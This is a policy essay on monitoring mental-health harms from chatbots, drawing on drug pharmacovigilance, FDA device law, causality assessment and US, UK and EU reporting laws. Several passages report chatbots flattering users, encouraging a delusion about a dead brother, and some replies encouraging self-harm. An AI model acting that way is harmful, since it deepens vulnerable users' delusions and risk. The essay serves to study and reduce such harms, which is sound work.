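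In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked their access to more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03), and these participants also saw more people in person. The difference was still present two weeks after they could use AI again, though only 442 people answered that survey.

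This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use causes social harm, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The harm appears small, and abstaining did not significantly improve emotional state or general psychological well-being. Participants also knew whether they were abstaining, which could have affected their answers.

The result gives little support for measuring dose in minutes. People who had spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, but those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. Medicine similarly distinguishes daily from cumulative dose, which is why smoking is usually measured in pack-years. However, people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

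Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots that varied in how strongly they sought a relationship. People were most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking versions, while the most intense ones put some of them off. Attachment here included sadness when a conversation ended, which was 6 percentage points higher with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones. If harm also peaked at moderate strength, investigators looking for a steady rise with dose could wrongly clear a harmful product.

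None of these trials measured whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports of serious harm, and only 42 mentioned intensive use. The others may have involved unrecorded heavy use, but the figure is a reason not to treat moderate use as safe.

### Heavy use as a symptom

Depression, loneliness and early psychosis may lead people to use chatbots more, which makes it hard to tell whether heavy use causes harm. Drug researchers faced the same problem with asthma inhalers. In 1992 Walter Spitzer and colleagues found that patients who used more of a common type of inhaler were more likely to die of asthma. The inhalers might have been dangerous, but people with severe asthma also need them more often.

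Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people and found 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression among daily users. They stress that depression could equally have led to the AI use. The survey also doesn't clearly show that symptoms increase with heavier use. Compared with people who never used AI, daily users scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap, so heavier use may still go with worse symptoms.

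Other studies suggest that distress does change how people use chatbots. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 71% higher odds of using AI for mental health support. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) found that people with more depressive symptoms had more conversations about loneliness and more late-night use. The link was too weak for screening. Given one person above the symptom threshold and one below it, a program analyzing their language would have ranked them correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

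Following people over time helps show whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use, but it has not settled the question. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. More social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both effects could be real, since lonely people may turn to chatbots and become lonelier.

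In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed 439 users of Character.AI for an average of 12 months. At the end, those who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or disclosed more to them had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But the researchers took all these measurements in the same survey, so the order of events is unclear.

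Investigators can therefore treat heavy use as a warning sign, as doctors do with inhalers, but not yet as a proven cause.

### Intended use and the FDA

In US law, a product is a medical device if, among other possibilities, its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Regulators can infer this intent from advertising, company statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The same chatbot model is therefore a device when a company sells it as a treatment for depression, but generally not when a company offers it for writing and research.

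Under the rule, a company's intent may be shown by its claims or by its knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. Industry groups had petitioned the FDA to drop the provisions on a company's knowledge, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. Under an exception in the 2021 rule, the FDA cannot infer a new use solely from a company's knowledge that health professionals use an authorised device that way. The exception does not mention products that were never authorised.

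The FDA could argue that an operator intends its chatbot for mental health support if the operator knows about this use and designs for it. So far the agency has mostly left general-purpose chatbots alone. Its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss AI devices for mental health, and the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools.

Marketing is another way to avoid device regulation. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out a separate policy for low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to promote relaxation or manage stress among the examples. In comments to the agency, Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, wrote that chatbots sometimes avoid regulation through wellness marketing and disclaimers.

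The US Government Accountability Office found no FDA-authorised chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026, although two companies have advertised an FDA designation for their purpose-built products. The designation speeds up review but does not guarantee authorisation. The main consequence for surveillance is that operators of general-purpose chatbots generally do not have to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, as device manufacturers do.

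Several groups want regulators to judge a product by what it does. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. According to Healthcare Dive, the American Medical Association has asked Congress to require FDA review of chatbots that diagnose or treat mental illness. These proposals would close a regulatory gap, but regulators would still have to decide when ordinary conversation becomes treatment.

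### Weighing benefit and risk without an indication

Suppose a self-employed man asks a chatbot how to complete a late tax return, then has it write a short program to sort his receipts. Three hours into the conversation, he writes that he can see no way out of his debts. He has used one product for three purposes with very different benefits and risks.

Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. If a regulator weighed all uses together, the benefits of the other 98% could make almost any harm to distressed users look acceptable. If it judged only the emotional conversations, it might remove a tool that the same people need for work.

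Medicine deals with this by judging each use of a drug separately. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict controls to prevent pregnancy, because the balance of benefit and risk was different for those patients than for pregnant women with nausea. A prescriber keeps such uses separate, but nobody does this for a chatbot. The man in the example did not decide to begin a new use at midnight.

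Even routine measurements of drug use depend on an indication. The World Health Organization compares drug consumption using the "defined daily dose", the assumed average daily amount for a drug's main use in adults. A chatbot has no main use, so it can't have a defined daily dose.

### Do these differences defeat the comparison?

A critic could say that drug surveillance works because every report about a drug involves roughly the same exposure. Chatbot users, however, help write what they are exposed to, illness can affect how much they use the chatbot, and an operator may replace a version before anyone notices a pattern. On this view, counting reports about "ChatGPT" is like counting reports about books. Some books have harmed some readers, but a single rate of harm for all books would not be very useful.

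This is a good argument against treating a brand name as a drug, but a less convincing one against surveillance, because different conversations can still have effects in common. Kirk's participants had thousands of different conversations, yet the versions of the model produced measurable differences in attachment. An investigator could therefore follow a feature, such as a warm persona or voice mode, across versions and brands. Drug regulators do something similar when they warn about a whole class, as the FDA did with antidepressants.

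Researchers can also track what people use chatbots for. In Perlis's survey, personal use of AI was associated with depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between depressive symptoms and overall frequency of use, but students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship had slightly more. Neither study establishes cause, but both suggest that measuring only total use can hide differences between purposes.

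Tracking harms by feature and use is difficult. Operators often change several features at once, so a new harm might come from the voice, the memory or the model. Software has to read conversations to sort them by use, which reduces users' privacy and produces errors. Investigators would also need a suitable comparison group, since people who choose a romantic persona differ from people who ask for recipes. The work is therefore harder than drug surveillance and its results will be less certain, but it is still worth doing if operators record versions and disclose when features change.

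### Consumer products and aviation

Consumer product law fits general-purpose chatbots better in one respect, because it does not require an indication. US manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission promptly if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and investigators can consider how people foreseeably use a product, including in ways the maker did not recommend. That suits a chatbot that people use for comfort although its operator sells it for work. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) describes this kind of use. But a defect is harder to identify in a chatbot that agreed too readily with one vulnerable person than in a battery that catches fire.

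NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is a useful model for reporting near misses. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to use it to describe, in confidence, mistakes that hurt nobody. Those who report promptly can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Dai and colleagues cite it as an inspiration, along with vaccine reporting. A similar system for chatbots would suit an operator's engineers and safety staff, who may see a dangerous reply before anyone acts on it. It would work less well for users, who have no professional training in recognising a near miss and no penalty to avoid.

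Medicine is still the better model for the illnesses that prompted these proposals, because consumer law and aviation have little experience of deciding whether a product worsened a psychosis that might have developed anyway. A surveillance system for chatbots could borrow the concept of foreseeable use from consumer law and confidential staff reports from aviation, and leave the assessment of individual patients to people trained in drug safety and psychiatry.

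## How would a report of harm be made, and how would its cause be judged?

People trained in drug safety can assess a case only if somebody reports it in enough detail. Bommasani and colleagues set out four choices in designing an adverse event system for AI: which events people should report, what information they should give, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Their recommendations need some changes for chatbots.

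### The four design choices

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because overly broad criteria have swamped some reporting systems with unimportant reports. But they also want regulators to learn of harms that nobody predicted, which a short list would make harder. A reporting system for chatbots could apply the short list only to operators, and let users and relatives report anything. Operators would have to report deaths, suicide attempts, hospital stays and new psychosis or mania whenever someone tells them that their chatbot may have contributed.

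A report could require more information when the harm is more severe. Someone who has lost sleep might fill in four boxes, while an operator reporting a death would also supply the conversation and the version records.

Bommasani and colleagues favour mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. They also suggest that a developer could be exempted if it tested its product sufficiently before release and published a summary. This exemption would work badly for psychiatric harms, because testing before release is likely to miss a harm that affects one user in ten thousand. Mandatory reporting also gives companies a reason not to look for harms, since they must report whatever they learn, so the law would also have to require operators to run a complaints channel and read the complaints.

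Bommasani and colleagues would send reports to agencies with expertise in the harm concerned, so a report of psychosis would go to a health regulator. Agencies need staff to read these reports. The US cybersecurity agency expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory reports of cyber incidents.

### Who would run the system?

In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed a framework called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, and an administrator combines the reports over time to find patterns in the system's behavior. The administrator also decides in advance which patterns would lead to action. In their ChatGPT example, OpenAI collects transcripts and comments from users, and returns to the previous model if the reports show that a new one is dangerously sycophantic.

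Unlike an ordinary complaints service, the framework acts on patterns as well as single cases. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing those complaints together. By contrast, researchers who analysed vaccine reports together found that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men.

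Dai and colleagues also compare two sets of complaints about ChatGPT from spring 2025. OpenAI withdrew its flattering April update after complaints on Twitter, but took no comparable step over accounts on Reddit of "spiritual delusions". The researchers suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people shared the problem, while Reddit presented individual stories. They also mention a simpler explanation, that a company can undo an update quickly but has no such remedy for delusions that develop over weeks. OpenAI did not describe new safeguards for users with signs of psychosis or mania until October.

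An operator that runs its own reporting system knows which version each person used and can fix a fault directly, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside body is more independent, but it sees only what people send and cannot change the product. Charities that run these systems often lose their funding. A regulator with the power to demand records from operators would avoid most of these problems.

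Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme to collect reports of AI-related mental health harms. They argue that the necessary knowledge is scattered: clinicians see patients but not the model's inner workings, developers see conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators can enforce rules but have no data to act on.

The public register that Bockting and colleagues want could cover every chatbot, whether or not it counts as a medical product. It would need its own staff and procedures, whereas the Yellow Card scheme already has them. It would also need clear rules on what to publish. Counts and coded summaries are useful, but a full account of an unusual delusion could identify the patient to neighbours or colleagues. Where a drug reporting scheme exists, extending it seems quicker and safer, provided the law lets it accept reports about products that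 are not medical devices.

### A model report

In this invented case, a 34-year-old woman becomes convinced that a chatbot is conscious and needs her protection, and her husband reports it after she leaves hospital. The form below combines the four elements of a valid drug report with questions from the "technological history" that Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists to take.

| Field | Entry |
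|---|---|
| **Patient** (required) | Woman, 34, initials only |
| **Reporter** (required) | Husband, with phone number. She has agreed to the report. |
| **Product** (required) | General-purpose chatbot, operator's phone app, typed messages |
| **Event** (required) | Believed the chatbot was conscious and had chosen her to protect it. First mentioned 16 March 2026. |
| **Seriousness** | In hospital 29 March to 7 April |
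| **Pattern of use** | Work emails since September 2025. From early March, four to six hours a night on coincidences and hidden messages. |
| **Attachment and influence** | Gave the chatbot a name. Took unpaid leave after discussing it with the chatbot. |
| **Stopping** | Stopped 29 March. Belief faded from about 4 April. |
| **Restarting** | Work emails only, from 27 April. Belief had not returned by 20 May. |
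| **Sleep** | About three hours a night from 10 March |
| **Medicines, alcohol, drugs** | Steroid tablets for asthma, 8 to 14 March. Antipsychotic from 30 March. No alcohol or illegal drugs known. |
| **Earlier illness, recent stress** | No earlier psychosis or mania. Mother died in February. |
| **Conversations** | She agrees to share messages from 1 to 29 March |
| **Operator to add** | Version and settings for each conversation, and any safety messages shown |

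The husband might not have mentioned the steroid tablets without a question about medicines on the form. Steroids can cause both insomnia and psychosis, and she began taking them eight days before he first heard of the belief. The answer about restarting is less informative than it looks, because she went back to the same chatbot for a different purpose.

### What a transcript proves

The transcript can show who raised an idea first and how the chatbot responded. Pierre and colleagues reviewed the logs of the woman who believed she could talk to her dead brother, and found that she had given ChatGPT details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later that she was "at the edge of something".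 A relative who had seen only the last messages could not have reported the warnings or how hard she had pressed the chatbot.

A transcript does not show whether the user believed the conversation or was writing fiction. It also leaves out drug use, bereavement and conversations with other chatbots unless the user mentions them. An eight-hour gap between messages doesn't prove that the user slept, though messages at 4 a.m. do prove that someone was awake. People can also delete conversations or send only screenshots of the most alarming messages.

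An assessor should ask for whole conversations and check them against the operator's copy. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that operators could sign a chatbot's messages cryptographically or keep secure logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder. They acknowledge that such logs would threaten privacy, given what people tell chatbots.

Transcripts are more useful alongside medical records. López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment.

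### Who may share it?

A living adult should normally decide whether to release their own conversations with the chatbot. But someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to weigh the decision, or may agree in the hope that the regulator will confirm they have made a great discovery. In that case, the reporter could send the form without the transcript, and the regulator could ask the chatbot's operator to preserve the conversations unread until the patient has recovered enough to choose. Patients should be able to release conversations from some dates and withhold others, and the regulator should remove details about other people.

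A parent would usually consent on a child's behalf. This could harm a child who had told the chatbot about abuse at home, so someone independent should be able to decide instead.

After a death, relatives cannot be sure that the law will let them read the person's chatbot conversations. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union generally covers only the living, although some EU countries have added their own rules for the data of the dead. Most US states have adopted a model law under which an executor can read the contents of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person had consented. Its drafters had messages between people in mind, and it is unclear whether conversations with a chatbot count as electronic communications.

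Access to a user's chats can depend on luck. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone. After a man killed his mother and himself, her estate sued OpenAI and complained that the company had declined to provide the full history of the son's chats.

Operators could reduce the uncertainty by letting adults name someone who may release their conversations after they die. If the user made no choice, a coroner could obtain the relevant part of the conversations and pass it to the regulator. Coroners in England and Wales can already require evidence for an inquest, though this power is harder to enforce against a company abroad.

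### Would anyone report?

Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, studied this question for the MHRA, which runs the Yellow Card scheme. They held 24 focus groups with 131 adults and another six with 39 people aged 13 to 17, and interviewed 30 professionals such as GPs, therapists and social workers. Ninety-three of the adults had a diagnosed mental health condition. The study examined four steps a person must complete before reporting: understanding that a product could cause harm, recognising the harm, knowing of a way to report it, and feeling confident and motivated enough to do so.

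Many participants saw mental health apps as low in both risk and benefit, and said they would delete one that did not work. Even when asked to imagine that bad advice from a fitness app had caused them a serious back injury, many said they would just stop using it without reporting the injury, because they would assume they were to blame.

Participants also thought it would be very hard to recognise harm in themselves, because their mental health varied for many reasons. Some worried that AI could repeat and amplify a person's negative thoughts, and that the person would be unlikely to notice. Participants trusted health professionals more than themselves to spot harm.

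No participant in the study by Humphreys and colleagues named the Yellow Card scheme unprompted as a way to report an app. The study lists not knowing how to report among the main reasons for not reporting, but participants were also confident they could find out how if they wanted to, so motivation seems the bigger obstacle. A Yellow Card report brings the reporter no treatment or compensation, and participants doubted that it would change anything. Almost all were impressed when they saw the website, but they wanted to report good and bad experiences through a single channel in the app. Teenagers were extremely unlikely to use a separate website and more likely to tell a teacher.

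The participants discussed mostly hypothetical harm from mental health apps, and people may act differently after a real crisis. Harm from general-purpose chatbots is probably less likely to be reported. Participants were most willing to speak up when a professional had recommended the app, since they could tell that person, but most people choose a chatbot themselves. If they delete their conversations when they give up on it, they also delete the evidence.

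Doctors often fail to report drug reactions as well. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) compared the reactions that researchers found through intensive data collection with those that anyone had reported, and found that a median of 94% went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. At those rates, 100 reports could represent from about 560 to 5,000 reactions, so multiplying a count of chatbot reports by a standard factor would not reliably estimate the true number.

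Deaths may be better reported than other harms. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, compared Yellow Card reports with English hospital records for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases, and from 7% to 168% for fatal reactions. Figures above 100% suggest that the hospital records were incomplete too. If deaths linked to chatbots are also better reported than other harms, a register would overstate the share of harms that are fatal, though probably by less than press coverage does.

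Training may help clinicians report more. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found a strong relation between under-reporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. For example, a psychiatrist who believes a report requires proof will hardly ever report a chatbot.

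Relatives are likely to be the most important source of reports about psychosis, because they can notice a change that the user cannot. They sent many of the reports the Human Line Project received.

### Judging the cause of one case

The most widely used method for judging a single report is the WHO-UMC system, developed by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. The assessor considers the timing of the event, what happened when the patient stopped and restarted the product, and whether anything else could explain the event, then assigns the report to one of six categories.

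| Category | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| **Certain** | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a convincing response to stopping, a specific and recognisable event, and a return on restarting if this is needed |
| **Probable** | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, and a reasonable response to stopping |
| **Possible** | Reasonable timing, but an illness or another product could also explain the event. Information on stopping may be missing. |
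| **Unlikely** | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations |
| **Conditional** | More information is needed or under review |
| **Unassessable** | Information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

The cause of a reported harm is harder to judge for a chatbot than for a drug. Many people have used a chatbot for months before anything goes wrong, so the date when their use changed matters more than the date when they started. A belief can outlast the conversations that strengthened it, whereas a drug leaves the body after the last dose. A delusion that persists after the user stops is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot was harmless. Improvement after stopping can also mislead, because people often lose access to the chatbot on the day they enter hospital and begin treatment.

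Restarting a suspected medicine can provide strong evidence that it caused a reaction, but *Adverse Reaction Reporting*, from New Zealand's medicines regulator Medsafe, expects this only where appropriate. Clinicians should not send a recovered patient back to a chatbot to see whether the psychosis returns. Some patients resume use on their own, perhaps with a different version of the chatbot.

Even for drugs, the cause is rarely judged "certain". In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026), three experts assessed reports sent to the FDA. A sample of 50 contained no "certain" case, so the researchers had to search for some. Only 6,228 of about 1.48 million reports from 2024 (0.4%) recorded that the event came back when the drug was restarted.

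The experts failed their own agreement test at first and had to discuss how to interpret the criteria. In the main study they reached a kappa of 0.76, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Assessors of chatbot cases would need similar practice. The study's best AI setup, which used a 2025 model, matched the experts in 80% of assessments. It did poorly on the "possible" category, scoring 0.29 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Most chatbot cases are likely to fall into that category, so such software could help sort reports but should not judge the cause.

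### The case of the dead brother

Pierre and colleagues describe a woman whose psychosis went away in hospital and came back after she had resumed using ChatGPT. This timing resembles the strongest kind of evidence that ChatGPT was the cause, but several other things changed at the same times.

| Factor | Before the first episode | During recovery | Before the second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | Intensive use of GPT-4o | Apparently interrupted | Extensive use, by then with GPT-5 |
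| **Sleep** | A 36-hour sleep deficit, then another sleepless night | Sleeping medication as needed | Little sleep during air travel |
| **Stimulant (methylphenidate)** | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| **Antidepressant (venlafaxine)** | Taking it | Gradually reduced | Taking it again |
| **Antipsychotic** | None | Started | Stopped after discharge |

Each row shows the pattern an assessor would expect from a cause. Besides the stimulant and the lack of sleep, the antidepressant could have contributed, because such drugs can trigger mania. Stopping an antipsychotic can also allow an illness to return. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the recurrence which factor was responsible, or whether several acted together.

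The case would be rated "possible". The first delusion took hold during long conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it, so the timing is reasonable. That rules out "unlikely", which applies when the timing makes a link improbable. The case would not reach "probable" because the other possible causes are strong, and that rating requires them to be unlikely.

One could argue for "probable" only for the first episode. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped the delusion to form, and few drug reports contain such direct evidence of how a product might have acted. But we cannot tell from the logs whether her conviction would have grown anyway during a second night without sleep. The second episode is weaker evidence because she found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement.

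In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, considers the chatbot unlikely to be the sole cause. The case could still be rated "possible", because the WHO-UMC system does not require a sole cause. The system also does not distinguish between a chatbot that triggers an illness and one that worsens it.

Assessors should record the chatbot's suspected role separately from the WHO-UMC causality category. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports that the Vanderbilt raters agreed 86.1% of the time when they sorted patients by the part AI played in their illness, but this agreement doesn't show that their judgments were correct.

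A "possible" case is still worth keeping because it can become part of a series. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* describes how the centre judges a series by the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. These overlap with the FDA's considerations for a warning, but also include whether different observers find the same link. More cases like this woman's would add little if all the patients were short of sleep and taking stimulants. Assessors should first follow up reports from people who were sleeping normally, had taken no relevant drugs and had kept their conversations.

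## What do existing laws and reporting channels collect?

Drug regulators can assemble a series of cases because manufacturers must forward reports of harm and anyone else may send one. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter pointed out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that governments had no comparable requirement for chatbots. European Union law comes close for the largest models, and several US states have passed laws under which they will collect information from operators. But most of the state channels open in 2027 or later, and much of the information they will collect is not about harm.

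A reporting channel can reveal an unexpected harm only if it accepts reports of events that nobody listed in advance and someone reads those reports together.

### Crisis referrals in California and Oregon

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, operators must report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and state how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026.

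Under the law, these reports "shall include only" the listed information, so operators can't add the number of users or conversations. Readers therefore can't calculate rates from the reports alone. An operator could publish those figures elsewhere, but the law doesn't require it.

An earlier draft of the law would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to a legislative analysis, *SB 243*. Comparing the first figure with the number of referrals would have shown roughly how often a detected user was offered help. The second would have been closer to a measure of the chatbot's behaviour, but hard to interpret, since a careful counsellor also asks about suicide. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it no longer requires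 them to report the results.

SB 243 also requires operators to tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". This notice is the closest the California laws come to a contraindication, but it doesn't specify which minors or what danger. Like "use with caution" on a drug label, it is too vague to act on. The parents of a 15-year-old with bipolar disorder would learn no more from it than any other parents. Adam's Law replaced some of SB 243's rules on minors but kept both the notice and the yearly report.

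Oregon has a similar law. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), as amended by the House on 27 February, requires operators to post their referral count and protocol on a public website by 31 December each year, but not to send either to a state office. Drug companies have 15 days to send an expedited report, while a chatbot's referral to a crisis line in January 2027 might not appear in a published count until December 2028, because each report covers the previous calendar year.

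The two states also define the product differently. Oregon's bill covers only systems that are designed to simulate a sustained relationship and that ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. California's definition covers a chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs", whatever its purpose. Eichen and Leong note that a chatbot may qualify just by remembering past interactions and meeting those needs when a user prompts it to. ChatGPT might therefore have to report in California but not in Oregon.

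MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026 but names only eleven. All these laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and a few extend the protocol to eating disorders or violence against others.

### Why a better detector raises the count

A referral happens when software decides that a user may be suicidal. The number of referrals therefore depends on the software as well as on the users. Let *N* be the number of conversations in a year and *C* the number in which the user expresses suicidal thoughts. If the detector finds a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, and each flag leads to one referral, then

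referrals = *s* × *C* + *f* × (*N* − *C*).

Operators will report only the total. The table shows what could happen to it at an imaginary operator with 10 million conversations a year.

| Situation | Conversations with suicidal thoughts | Share detected | False alarms among other conversations | Referrals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 40% | 0.01% | about 5,000 |
| The chatbot makes more users suicidal | 12,000 | 40% | 0.01% | about 5,800 |
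| Fewer users are suicidal and the detector improves | 8,000 | 80% | 0.01% | about 7,400 |
| The detector becomes too sensitive | 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% | about 15,000 |

Referrals rise by 16% when harm increases, and by 48% when the users' condition and the software both improve. An oversensitive detector triples referrals without any change among the users, and two-thirds of the referrals are then false alarms.

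The count would also rise if more people used the chatbot, or if the same person received several referrals in one night. Even a perfect detector would count suicidal thoughts from any cause, and many people who confide in a chatbot were suicidal before they opened it.

The count may miss the worst replies. A reply that encourages self-harm, as some did in the logs that Moore and colleagues examined, is counted only if it also points the user to a crisis service. A conversation with a man in a manic episode who never mentions suicide also adds nothing to the count.

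The figures are still useful. If a large operator reported no referrals, its detector would almost certainly not be working. Researchers will also be able to compare the protocols operators describe. But if regulators or journalists treated a high referral count as a sign of a dangerous product, an operator could improve its reputation by making its detector worse.

### Complaints and audits under Adam's Law

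Adam's Law creates two channels for reports of harm. From July 2027, operators that admit children must run a public mechanism for outsiders to report "an incident regarding a child safety risk", according to the enacted text on GovBuddy. By January 2028, the state's Attorney General must open one for consumer complaints about companion chatbots.

The Attorney General's channel is the more promising because it can gather complaints about every operator in one place. The text also doesn't restrict it to children, so a man whose wife became psychotic after using a chatbot could presumably complain there. But the law leaves the details to the Attorney General, including which questions to put on the form, whether to look for patterns and whether to publish the results. Enforcement staff may read complaints mainly for evidence that someone broke the law. They could then set aside the case of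 an adult who became manic after weeks of flattery, since the law's rule against excessive praise protects only children.

Operators can investigate reports more easily, but they don't have to forward them. If five operators each heard of two similar cases, none would have much reason to suspect a pattern, but someone who saw all ten might. Families can sue over several of the law's safety requirements, but only public prosecutors can take action over a missing or useless reporting channel.

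Operators have further duties if they know that a child user has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". The phrase could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations or that the conversations led to it. Either way, the operator must tell a parent if practicable, but doesn't have to tell the state. It must also keep, for at least three years, any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, and must not delete the child's account during that time.

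The duty to keep records could still help an investigator, but it is narrow. It would not clearly cover months of conversation about a secret mission unless the conversation also indicated a risk of self-harm.

The law requires operators to have an outside auditor check their compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that. They must also get a new audit before any major change that their own risk assessment links to greater danger for children. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including many makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032. The auditor examines policies, internal controls and tests of safeguards, so an operator could pass while its chatbot caused a harm that nobody had thought to test for.

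Outsiders will see little of the audit results. Operators must send the Attorney General a summary of each audit and post a shorter one online. The Attorney General can ask for the full report only for cause, and has to keep it confidential.

An earlier version of the bill, dated 25 June and analysed by the California Assembly's privacy committee (July 2026), would have let people read other reports sent to the same operator. It would also have given qualified researchers anonymised audit data and required a yearly report from the Attorney General. The legislature removed all three provisions before passing the bill, although GovBuddy's summary of the law still mentions the yearly report. Letting people read each other's reports might have helped parents and journalists notice a pattern early, at some risk to the privacy of the children involved.

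### What the Yellow Card scheme accepts

Britain's Yellow Card scheme already takes reports about some mental health software. In January 2026 the MHRA told the public that they could report harm or distress from "regulated" digital mental health technologies, meaning products that are legally medical devices. A product can be a medical device because, for example, its maker claims that it diagnoses, treats or manages a mental health condition. Products that offer only general wellbeing support are often not medical devices.

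The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer them for general use, not as treatments, so these chatbots appear to fall outside the scheme. The MHRA does not mention them in its announcement. It advises people to check whether a product is regulated by looking for a safety mark on it or searching an online register. Someone reporting a problem with a medicine never has to check this, and a worried relative trying to report a chatbot may give up at this step.

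Companies that make medical software must report serious incidents to the MHRA, under rules the government strengthened in June 2025. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) uses therapy chatbots as an example and mentions replies that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions. A company could therefore have to report a reply from a regulated therapy app, but not the same reply to the same person from ChatGPT, even if both products ran on the same model.

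Even for regulated products, companies often have no list of known reactions, like the one on a drug label, to compare a report with. The MHRA cites a review in which only 26% of trials of digital mental health tools reported adverse events in their main publication.

Au Yeung and colleagues propose extending the scheme to general-purpose chatbots, which would fill the largest gap in Britain's reporting system. The MHRA would probably need new legal powers to make operators report or hand over records, but it might be able to accept voluntary reports from the public sooner.

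### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Its definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system directly or indirectly led to.

Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, will have to inform national authorities within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, or within 10 days if someone has died. General-purpose chatbots are not normally in this category. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Because the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, in practice it should start no earlier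 than those rules.

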